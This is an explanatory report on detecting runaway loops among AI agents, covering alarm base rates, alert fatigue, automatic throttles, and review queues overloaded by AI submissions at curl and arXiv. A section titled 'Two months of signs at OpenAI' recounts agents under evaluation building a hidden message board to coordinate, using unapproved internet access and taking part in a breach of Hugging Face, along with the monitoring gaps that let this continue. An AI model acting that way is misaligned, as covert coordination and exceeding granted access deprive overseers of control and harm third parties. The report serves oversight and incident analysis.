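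Recent results on early warning signs are mixed at best. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signs failed to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in three simple models with several interacting variables, the signs may appear only very close to the tipping point.

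Two theoretical papers on adaptive systems disagree about whether collapse gives warning. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) predicts that variance and autocorrelation rise before coordination among agents breaks down. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that systems with strong feedback and little new variety collapse abruptly, without these signs. An abrupt collapse can still give warning, as in the main example in Scheffer and colleagues. Which prediction applies to a real group of agents depends on how they interact.

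### Tests on AI agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for slow recovery in a simulated community of GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in shared factories, exchanged messages and had to consume resources every day to survive. The researchers instructed half of the agents, on average, to reject a particular value. They estimated the community's distance from collapse as the number of agents between its stable size and the size below which it tended to die out.

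| Value that agents rejected | Estimated distance from collapse | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The order is what the theory predicts, but there are only four conditions, and both columns come from the same set of simulations. The researchers also measured deviations from each run's average population, so a community still growing toward its stable size would show high autocorrelation even without shocks to recover from. Above all, the experiment compares different communities, so it doesn't test whether autocorrelation rises within one community in time to warn of its collapse.

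*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested timing, but in single models rather than groups. Language models sometimes start repeating themselves and continue until they reach the length limit. The researchers marked where each repetition began in responses from three small models and set every monitor to raise false alarms on at most 5 percent of the healthy responses used for calibration.

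Several monitors identified faulty responses almost equally well but raised the alarm at very different times. In two of the three models, those trained on the model's internal activity usually gave their first alarm before the repetition began, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead. In the third, they mostly gave it afterward. Six simpler indicators, based on length, repeated text or the model's confidence, gave early warnings only slightly more often than random alarms did.

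Similar tests on groups of agents should be feasible, because an operator can rerun agents far more easily than an ecologist can repeat an experiment on a lake. The operator could start 100 copies of a group in a test environment, slowly increase the load in half of them, and record variance and autocorrelation in all 100. The copies under constant load would show how often the signs appear by chance. Because the load rises gradually, the operator would still learn little about sudden changes, such as an edited instruction that immediately pushes n above 1.

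## Why alarms are missed or ignored

Detecting a change within five minutes doesn't help if nobody acts on the report. People respond less to alarms when most of them need no action, which is called alert fatigue. Suppose a hospital's purchasing software sends a manager 50 warnings a day about heavily revised orders, and 49 concern orders that agents are revising for good reasons. After a month, the manager stops opening the warnings and misses the one about the glove agents.

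Sending fewer alarms would help with fatigue, but not with other failures that look the same from outside. The alarm may be missing because nobody logged revisions. It may go to the wrong people, such as a software team that can't decide whether the discount or the delivery limit matters more. Or the manager may read it but not understand it, because it contains only "order 4471: 240".

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security teams, defines fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless events that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. A team counts as fatigued if any quantity exceeds its tolerance. Only the fall in accuracy measures a decline. An understaffed team, for example, can leave alerts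 unread on its first day.

### One real alarm in a hundred

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99 percent of the time, someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose 1 in 10,000 agent-hours (one agent running for one hour) is runaway, and a detector catches 99 percent of those hours but also flags 1 percent of healthy ones. In a million agent-hours, it produces these results:

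| | Runaway hours | Healthy hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1 in 100. A company with 1,000 agents working around the clock would get about 240 false alarms a day and two or three real ones. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 40 hours of work a day.

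Catching every runaway hour would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 1 healthy hour in 10,000, a hundredth of the assumed false-alarm rate. Raising the threshold of a detector such as CUSUM reduces false alarms but delays real ones. An operator can also apply the detector only where runaway is more likely, for example to pairs of agents that can both change the same order. If 1 in 100 of their hours were runaway, half the alarms would be real without any improvement to the detector.

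Axelsson's example was a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson assumed that operators would tolerate false alarms up to about half the total. He considered this generous, because research on power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would have lost faith in the alarms by then. Nobody had tested this for intrusion alarms.

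### Grouping alarms and combining indicators

Grouping software combines alarms that probably share a cause into one item. If the company's 240 false alarms come from 20 causes, such as a nightly restart, and two real alarms come from two other causes, the staff have 22 items to check and 1 in 11 is real. But the software may put a real alarm into the nightly-restart group, and the staff may then dismiss it with the rest.

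Requiring two indicators to agree can help even more. If each one catches 99 percent of runaway hours and flags 1 percent of healthy ones, and their errors are independent, only 1 healthy hour in 10,000 is flagged by both. Together they still catch 98 of the 100 runaway hours in a million. The benefit shrinks quickly if the indicators tend to be wrong at the same time.

| Chance that the second indicator flags a healthy hour that the first has flagged | False alarms per million agent-hours | Share of alarms that are real |
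|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 49% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 1% |

Message counts and token costs would make a poor pair of indicators, because a busy morning raises both. Reply depth and the share of revisions that restore an earlier value are probably more independent. In the worst case, the two indicators measure the same thing. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules at a large internet company that both checked whether the same kind of component was running. Engineers had written them separately, so each failure produced two alerts.

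Waiting for a second alarm from the same agent has a similar effect, because a runaway usually persists, unlike a random error. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all. But waiting doesn't help if the threshold is too low, because the same false alarm will recur.

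In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested ways to rank alerts using the alerts around them. They combined five signals, including how many alerts a computer had produced, how many different rules those alerts came from, and how rare each type was. For each of eight datasets, they set the signals' weights using the other seven. A real alert ranked above a false one 92 percent of the time on average, compared with 72 percent when they ranked alerts by severity.

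The dataset with the lowest share of real alerts had 44 among 9,186. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, compared with an average of 28.6 in the top tenth by severity. Even so, only about 1 in 21 alerts in the combined ranking's top tenth was real. The best results used alerts that came after the one being ranked, so with a one-hour window, an alert's rank isn't final until 30 minutes after it arrives. Using only earlier alerts lowered the average score by 17 percent. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, and the study did not measure analysts' fatigue.

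This ranking could work badly for loops. Its best single signal was the number of different rules that fired, because a harmless fault tends to set off one rule many times while an attack sets off several. The glove agents would set off a rule about revisions 120 times an hour and perhaps no other rule, so they would look like a harmless fault. An operator looking for loops should give more weight to repetition.

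### How many alarms people receive

Published figures for alarm volume differ by a factor of thousands, partly because they count different things. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) found no standard benchmark for security teams. It puts the median organization at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, but cites other reports with figures well above 10,000.

Automated monitoring can produce far more alerts than anyone could read. Yu and colleagues collected nine days of alerts from over 200 systems and found that more than 70 percent of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day. Some systems produced tens of thousands a day without a single failure. Many of these alerts came from thresholds set too low or from scheduled restarts. A filter removed about 95 percent of alerts in tests on four systems, but at that rate a system with 288,000 alerts a day would still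 have about 14,000 left.

Evidence about how people respond to alarms comes mostly from surveys. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that two-thirds of security teams can't keep up with their alerts, and that in many organizations nearly half go uninvestigated. SANS, the training institute that published the paper, highlights its calculation that spending ten minutes on each alert would take nearly 94 analysts at 4,500 alerts a day, though it would take only about two at the median of 100. The paper argues for combining AI with human analysts and was sponsored by a company, TandemTrace.

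The security company Prophet Security surveyed 250 professionals, who said their teams left 28 percent of alerts uninvestigated on average. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that 60 percent of the respondents recalled an uninvestigated alert that later became a serious incident. This is not the share of alerts that became incidents, since a respondent could answer yes after one such case in several years.

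*Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents used in production to check software releases, inspect systems and diagnose alerts for the shopping search engine of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Over six months, alerts needing human attention fell by 75 percent and the average time to resolve a problem fell by more than half. Engineers may have responded faster because they received fewer alerts, or because the agents had already found the cause, which they identified correctly 80 percent of the time. A comparison with the month before can't separate these explanations or rule out the effects of other changes at the company.

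None of these figures directly measures fatigue, because an unread alert may only mean that the team was busy. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach at the US retailer Target as an example of people overwhelmed by noise despite a vendor's warnings, but a single case can't show how people's responses change with the number of alerts. An operator could test for fatigue by planting a few realistic test alarms each month and recording what share people answer and how quickly. If that share fell as false alarms increased, that would be good evidence of fatigue.

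### Alerting on harm to users

Many operations teams reduce alarms by waking someone only when users are affected, for instance when requests fail or take too long. Engineers check internal causes, such as a busy processor, on a screen or in a report during the day. One rule at the company Yu and colleagues studied raised an alert whenever processor use passed 40 percent, which often harms nobody. An alarm on failed requests also catches problems whose causes no engineer thought to list.

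Alerting only on harm delays the warning. Suppose a hospital has 300 boxes of gloves and uses 100 a week when its agents get stuck in a loop of repeated revisions. An alarm on the revisions could sound within minutes, while an alarm on empty shelves would sound three weeks later. Alerting on harm also assumes that the operator can observe it. If a company's agents flood a stranger's inbox, the company's own users notice nothing.

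A compromise is to alert on harm that is close and predictable. The hospital could raise an alarm when its stock will last ten days, delivery takes seven, and no supplier has confirmed an order. This rule works whatever the cause and leaves three days to act. For an overloaded service, the age of the oldest request could trigger the alarm.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that on August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital had a warning about an internal fault 89 minutes before the fault did any visible harm. A technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. Obsolete code on the eighth kept sending orders for customers whose requests Knight had already filled.

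At 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight began sending emails to a group of staff that named the order router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them. In the next 45 minutes, the router made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

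The emails at Knight look more like a missing alarm than a case of alert fatigue, since they were never part of the firm's monitoring. Their wording may also have contributed, because Knight had stopped using the Power Peg function in 2003 and a reader could have taken "disabled" as good news.

The harm was visible once trading began, but Knight responded slowly. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the obsolete code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

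### Two months of signs at OpenAI

OpenAI had much longer to react in 2026, when agents it was separately training and testing began leaving each other messages in an internal software service. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

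| Date | Signal or response |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and some unapproved internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to agents using the board and decide not to stop the evaluation |
| July 4 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of the service |
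| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, but the leaders of the response don't know about the board |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and agents start a new one |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert reports unusual API calls, and OpenAI begins stopping evaluations |
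| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were involved in the breach |

Redwood Research, which investigated the incident independently, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in July, or nearly 60 per agent.

The observation in late May didn't reach the people who later led the response. The alert on June 27 reached staff who found its source but apparently didn't grasp its importance. Nothing in this sequence suggests that people had grown tired of alarms. OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning raised no alarm because OpenAI had not applied them to these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but testing a monitor on a known incident doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms in an ordinary week.

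The base-rate problem should have been mild here because these agents were supposed to work alone. The normal number of messages between them was zero, so even one was a strong signal. But it was hard to know where to look, since the service wasn't built for messages.

The signs in May, June and July all involved the same service. If the leaders of the July 5 response had searched for earlier reports about that service, they might have connected the signs. The connection, like the significance of Knight's emails, was harder to see at the time than in hindsight, because large companies record many odd observations that lead to nothing.

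### Automatic limits and human judgment

Software can slow an agent within a second of an alarm, while a person needs minutes to read the alarm and decide what to do. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes. If they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the $2 million limit on the account holding them in under a second. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but it had not connected this limit to an automatic stop. A stop at $2 million might also have interrupted legitimate trading on other days, because the account held positions from several sources.

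Whether to act on alarms automatically depends on what share of them are real and how much damage a wrongful stop causes. With about 100 false alarms for each real one, an automatic response is worthwhile only if responding to a real alarm prevents at least 100 times as much damage as a wrongful stop causes. The figures in the first column are assumptions.

| Response and its cost if the alarm is false | Damage it has to prevent if 1 alarm in 100 is real | Damage it has to prevent if half are real |
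|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent for ten minutes: $1 | About $100 | About $1 |
| Pause it until a person looks: $50 | About $5,000 | About $50 |
| Shut it down and lose its work: $500 | About $50,000 | About $500 |

A throttle is easier to justify than a shutdown, mainly because it is easier to reverse. But some pauses can't be fully undone. If software stops a hospital's purchasing agent after it has cancelled an old order but before it places the new one, the hospital has no order. Throttling a service can also cause a surge of retries.

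A detector can also wrongly stop many agents at once. If a model update makes 1,000 agents write slightly more, it could stop them all in the same minute. An operator could cap automatic stops at 50 agents and require a person to approve any more, but a real runaway among the other 950 would then continue until that person answered.

People can recognize a real shortage or product launch that a rule would treat as a fault, but they also make mistakes under pressure. Knight's staff made the failure worse, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue, and the owner of Ash and Flux shut down an agent that was working normally.

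OpenAI has since required responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. The 30-minute rule would have suited the June 27 alert, if OpenAI had classed it as severe, because the breach was still two weeks away. It would have been too slow for Knight, where 30 minutes was two-thirds of the episode. For failures that fast, an automatic throttle could slow the agent first, then give a person 30 minutes to decide whether to lift the throttle or shut the agent down.

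## Human review queues overwhelmed by AI-generated submissions

Editors, moderators and software maintainers can run out of time just as the people who check alarms do. They judge papers, stories and bug reports, which AI has made much easier to produce than to check. A review queue is overloaded when submissions arrive faster than people can judge them. A long queue isn't necessarily overloaded. If a journal's editors return from vacation to 200 unread papers, but can judge 100 a week and receive only 80 new ones, they will catch up in ten weeks.

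Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quotes a comparison of the cost of producing and reviewing AI findings from Contrast Security, a security vendor. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in labor. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check.

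### Waiting times near full capacity

Suppose reviewers can judge 100 submissions a week on average. If submissions arrive at random and review times vary randomly too, the standard formula for a single queue is

$$\text{mean time in the system} = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

| Arrivals per week | Mean time from arrival to decision | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
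| 50 | 0.02 weeks (about 3 hours) | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 weeks (about 17 hours) | 9 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps rising | Grows by 10 a week |

If reviewers can handle 100 submissions a week, a 10 percent rise in weekly arrivals, from 90 to 99, makes the average time from submission to decision ten times as long. Reviewers lose time whenever the queue is empty, and near full capacity they have almost no slack to make up for it. At 110 arrivals a week, about 520 submissions are waiting after a year, and a new one waits over five weeks.

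These are long-run averages, and at 99 arrivals a week the queue would take years to settle at its average. A few months of short waits therefore don't show that the queue is safe. Waits are also longer than the formula predicts if submissions arrive in batches, as they do when one person sends everything an AI scan found.

A review queue can become overloaded without any increase in submissions. If each submission takes 10 percent longer to read, capacity falls from 100 to about 91 a week. With 90 submissions arriving each week, the average time in the queue then rises from 0.1 weeks to 1.1.

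### Whether the queue feeds itself

If 110 researchers each finish a paper every week, the backlog grows forever, but no submission causes another. The branching ratio n is 0, so the growth comes from outside the queue and is not runaway behavior. A feedback loop forms only if delay, rejection or automated reviewing leads to further submissions.

Slow review can prompt an author to submit again, as a slow service prompts retries. In software security, it also gives others time to find and report the same flaw. Stenberg's slides list duplicates as a consequence of several people running the same tools.

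The curl project unintentionally tested whether delays prompt more submissions when it refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg warned that reports might surge when curl reopened, with more duplicates than usual. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, reported only seven submissions in the first week, close to the spring's rate of just over one a day. This is evidence against a strong effect of delay at curl. However, someone who can't submit a report may move on to another project, while someone waiting for an answer may write again.

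Some rejected submissions come back. If a journal rejects half its submissions and 60 percent of the rejected ones return, n is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Seventy new papers a week then become 100 submissions, enough to fill the reviewers' time. But n can exceed 1 this way only if a rejection leads to more than one new submission, for instance because the author splits the paper.

Refusing a report may not end curl's work on it. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the CVE program, which gives published vulnerabilities their standard numbers, has an appeals process. If curl denies a number to a real flaw, somebody else will assign one.

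Automated reviewing could create the strongest feedback loop. If a journal's AI reviewer answered within a minute, an author's agent could submit 20 versions of a paper, read the criticism and submit 20 more. Human reviewing time would no longer limit the exchange. Neither arXiv nor curl has described such a loop.

A related loop exists at curl. Stenberg writes that whenever the project announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, an "army of AI-using researchers" searches for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes, but he doesn't say how many reports result. In spring 2026, about 15 percent of reports led to a confirmed vulnerability, so each announced vulnerability would have to prompt nearly seven new reports for n to reach 1. That seems high for an average, and most of the growth in reports probably comes from cheaper tools and more people using them.

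### Backlog age and reviewer hours

The total number of submissions is a late warning because it doesn't account for how long each one takes to review. In the example below, a journal's reviewers have 100 hours a week. About 30 good papers arrive every week, while the other submissions increase slightly and all of them become longer.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
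| Submissions per week | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| Minutes to review each | 60 | 63 | 66 | 69 |
| Reviewer hours needed per week | 90 | 97 | 103 | 110 |
| Reviewer hours spent per accepted paper | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Weekly growth of the backlog | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

By the fourth month, volume is only 7 percent higher and still below the original capacity of 100. Reviewer hours per accepted paper have risen by 23 percent, and they were already rising in the second month, before a lasting backlog formed. The age of the oldest unjudged submission starts to rise in the third month.

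Both indicators can mislead. Editors can lower the backlog's age by rejecting old papers unread, and tired reviewers can lower the hours per accepted paper by skimming. Hours per accepted paper rise if the journal raises its standards, even if the submissions have not changed. An editor should therefore also have a second reviewer check a few decisions, and note when the standards change.

The number of confirmed but unfinished cases is another useful measure of backlog. At curl, pending vulnerabilities rose from 13 to 18 in one week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Work that reviewers drop is also a sign of overload. In a *Release presentation*, curl said it had few new features because it had focused on vulnerability reports.

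### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

arXiv is a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, after volunteer moderators have checked them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last figure was a record, and those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers.

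On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month as a "stopgap". Rejected papers count toward the limit, which weakens the loop in which rejections lead to more submissions. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, papers that a co-author submits don't count, and a separate limit of three active submissions dates from 2024.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) of the news site 404 Media that a fairly small share of authors was submitting many low-quality papers, which took so much of the moderators' time that good papers could wait days or weeks. A cap on submissions per person suits that problem, but its effect depends on how unevenly people submit. If 950 people send one paper each and 50 send ten each, a cap of two cuts the total from 1,450 to 1,050. But it cuts nothing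 if each of the 50 has four co-authors who can each submit two of the ten papers. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to use this loophole.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is 4.4 percent more than in September, but October has an extra day, and the daily average rose by only 1 percent. Submissions had grown by nearly 3 percent a month over the previous two years. One month can't show whether the cap slowed growth, since nobody knows how many papers arXiv would have received without it. But the record shows that a cap per author doesn't limit the total, because the number of authors can keep growing.

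Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to the time that volunteers can spare. Someone using AI tools may now get from a question to a result in days, but the cap applies to that person's third good paper just as it does to spam. Avasthi also says that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while Gault gives a sixfold rise for all of computer science. Avasthi's version is more plausible because computer science is arXiv's largest field, and Gault's figure would fit the totals only if the field had made up at most a fifth of submissions in 2024 or other fields had shrunk.

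Research funders have also capped submissions. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after finding that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

### The curl project's changing flood

In September 2025, seven experienced curl maintainers handled three or four vulnerability reports a week, and somebody usually responded within an hour (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Many reports at the time were what Stenberg calls slop, describing invented functions and crashes that never happened. The project then changed its rules several times.

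| Date | What curl did | Reports received |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 2026 | Stopped paying rewards and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub | Fell substantially within a month |
| March 1 | Returned to HackerOne, still without rewards | More than one a day by May, double the 2025 rate |
| July | Refused all vulnerability reports | One, by private email |
| August 3 | Reopened | Seven in the first week |
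| October 26 | Moved less severe reports into public view | Ten a day in the week before, eight in a week of mid-November |

HackerOne and GitHub are websites where people can report flaws to software projects. The fall after January is hard to interpret because curl stopped paying rewards and changed where people send reports at the same time. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg suspected that some people hadn't worked out where to send them. The May rate comes from a post by Stenberg, quoted in the link blog *26th May 2026* (2026). Rewards can't explain that second rise, since curl no longer offered them.

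According to Stenberg's October slides, each report takes hours to days to handle, and better reports take longer. If a report takes four hours on average, the 2025 rate required about 14 hours of work a week. Ten reports a day, the rate that Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* gives for several days, would require 280 hours a week, which is full-time work for all seven maintainers.

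Reports to curl slowed for at least a week in November. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, counted eight new reports, none of them a vulnerability. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, reported that curl had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish. The project had also just received 25 findings from an AI scanner, which it postponed until after its next release. Most reports now go straight to GitHub, which makes them harder to count, so curl's data on volume is less reliable than before.

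### Whom each response excludes

| Response | People it excludes or burdens | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Prolific authors, and anyone who submits for a group | Record submissions at arXiv in the first month |
| Submission fee | People with little money or no international payment method | Clarkesworld decided against one |
| No reward | People who can't afford to work unpaid | Reports to curl fell, then rose to a higher rate |
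| Endorsement or identity check | Newcomers without contacts or accepted documents | arXiv submissions kept rising |
| Reputation | First-time submitters | curl wanted it as an extra filter |
| Automated screening | Honest people whom it flags by mistake | Critics doubted that arXiv could enforce its ban |
| Closure | Everyone, including people with urgent reports | Rest for curl's maintainers and no flood afterward |

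*Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that pays for stories, closed to submissions on February 20, 2023. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had received about 500 machine-written stories that month and about 700 by people. The magazine reopened in March. Clarke had argued against submission fees because they would turn away too many genuine writers, and against identity services because they don't work equally well in every country. Accepting only writers who had submitted before would have shut out new ones.

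arXiv did tighten its check on newcomers. Since January 2026, a new author has needed an endorsement from an established one, and an academic email address is no longer enough. This excludes independent researchers more than members of a large laboratory, who can ask a colleague. September's record came eight months later, so the rule didn't stop the growth, though growth might have been faster without it.

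arXiv has also shifted part of its queue to others. Singh (2025) notes that, since October 31, 2025, its computer science section has required proof of peer review for survey articles and position papers. This saves the moderators' time, but somebody at a journal or conference has to read those papers first.

Closure had some hidden drawbacks. At the spring rate, curl would have received about 30 reports in July, four or five of them describing real vulnerabilities. Few of those reports seem to have arrived in early August, and nobody knows how many of the flaws remained unreported. Customers with paid support contracts were exempt, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced, so the closure mainly excluded people who used curl for free. Stenberg saw no slowdown at other projects that stayed open.

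Opening the queue to more reviewers avoids most of these exclusions. Since October 26, anyone has been able to help assess curl's low- and medium-severity reports, which make up over 90 percent of submissions. Stenberg accepts that attackers can now read about some flaws before a fix is available. By late November, the project had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. AI-assisted contributions were already growing before the policy, so the policy may explain only part of the increase. The newcomers' work also needs review, and curl now limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, with or without AI.

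### How good the submissions are

Many AI-assisted submissions are useful, so ignoring them would cause harm. In *ignore the slop*, curl's maintainer, Stenberg (2026), says that false reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months involved AI. Most were accurate. There are still isolated exceptions. In August, for example, curl banned a researcher after an AI had badly misled them (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*).

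*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. OSS-Scanner is an Anthropic service that searches important open-source software for vulnerabilities. The curl project had asked to join, and on November 5 it received a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities.

| The maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
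| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the findings the scanner reported as vulnerabilities, 91 percent were therefore real problems, but only 11 percent were vulnerabilities. The wrong finding recommended replacing safe code with code that would have created the flaw it described. These percentages depend on curl's standards, which the project had recently raised for the least severe vulnerabilities. They also describe one batch from one scanner, so they may not apply to reports from the public.

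Reviewing even correct findings can be a poor use of time. Stenberg says they tend to describe problems no user has ever encountered. Eleven of the bugs were still open on November 18, and Stenberg was considering leaving the program if future findings were as trivial. Reviewer hours per vulnerability would reflect the time spent on such findings better than a count of false reports, which would make the batch look excellent.

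arXiv's moderators describe a different problem, with more "thin papers of narrow scope" and studies divided into several articles. But arXiv's announcement gives no share of papers that were poor or rejected, so it can't be compared with curl's figures. A software flaw is also easier to check than the value of a paper, because a reporter can include a program that triggers it.

### Why detecting AI-written text doesn't measure load

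A detector of AI-written text would have flagged every one of curl's recent reports, so it would not have helped sort them. Discarding the flagged reports from OSS-Scanner would have removed 4 useless findings and 41 that identified real problems. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg writes that maintainers rarely care how somebody found a flaw. They need to know whether it is real and how serious it is.

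The detector would also miss the source of much of the reviewers' work. A person's two-line report of a complicated flaw can take days to investigate, while an AI-written report with a working demonstration might take an hour. AI reports to curl run to hundreds of lines, which is a burden, but an editor can limit length directly. The project's disclosure policy asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words and doesn't ban AI.

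arXiv's ban on careless AI use relies on visible errors instead of writing style. An author risks a year's suspension for invented references or for leaving a chatbot's instructions in the paper, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. This is much fairer to people who use AI to improve their English. But authors can remove such errors with a quick check and still submit a paper that wastes a moderator's afternoon. A source in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) also doubted that arXiv could enforce its policy at scale.

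Measuring load directly is simpler. Reviewers can record when they start and finish each submission in a random sample of, say, 50 a month, along with the result. If the average review time rises from 60 minutes to 69, the editor knows that capacity has fallen by 13 percent, whether or not AI wrote the submissions.

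## Who can see enough of the traffic

An indicator is useful only if someone can see all the records needed to calculate it. An editor can measure a review queue from one journal's records, but a loop between several companies' agents may leave only a harmless-looking fragment in each company's log.

| Party | What it can usually observe | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Company running the agent | Everything its agents receive, send and do | What other companies' agents do with its messages |
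| Model provider | Text going in and out of its models, for all its customers | Agents that run on other providers' models |
| Platform or tool provider | All agents' requests to its own service | What prompted a request, and what the agent does elsewhere |
| Cloud or network operator | Computing use, and the timing, size and addresses of traffic | Usually the content, because of encryption |
| Public authority | Whatever the law entitles it to and companies report | Nearly everything else, until it investigates |

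Model providers have the widest view of content, but a single provider rarely sees the traffic of every company in a chain. If four providers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market and companies choose independently, the chance that one provider serves all four companies in a chain is about 3.5 percent. Even when one does, the messages arrive under four accounts, and the provider may not keep them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported that some providers offered customers a no-logging option, and that Google's version deleted logs after 72 hours. The paper adds that a provider can check activity as it happens without storing it.

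A cloud operator can notice a very large deployment by the resources it uses. A slow loop among four agents uses almost none.

### A loop through four companies

Suppose a hospital buys gloves from a distributor, which buys from a manufacturer, which ships with an outside carrier. Each of the four has an agent. The hospital's agent revises an order in response to about half of all delivery time changes. The distributor's agent splits each revised order into four shipments, and the manufacturer's agent books a new pickup for each shipment. The carrier's agent changes a delivery time for 60 percent of those pickups.

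The chain used to end there because the carrier only posted the changes on a web page. Then the carrier began sending them directly to the hospital's agent, which turned the chain into a loop that takes a day to complete.

| Agent | Loop messages received, first day | Loop messages sent, first day | Sent per message received | Received ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 62 |
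| Distributor | 5 | 20 | 4 | 31 |
| Manufacturer | 20 | 20 | 1 | 124 |
| Carrier | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 124 |

The next day, the hospital receives 12 messages instead of 10. The growth per lap is the product of the four ratios:

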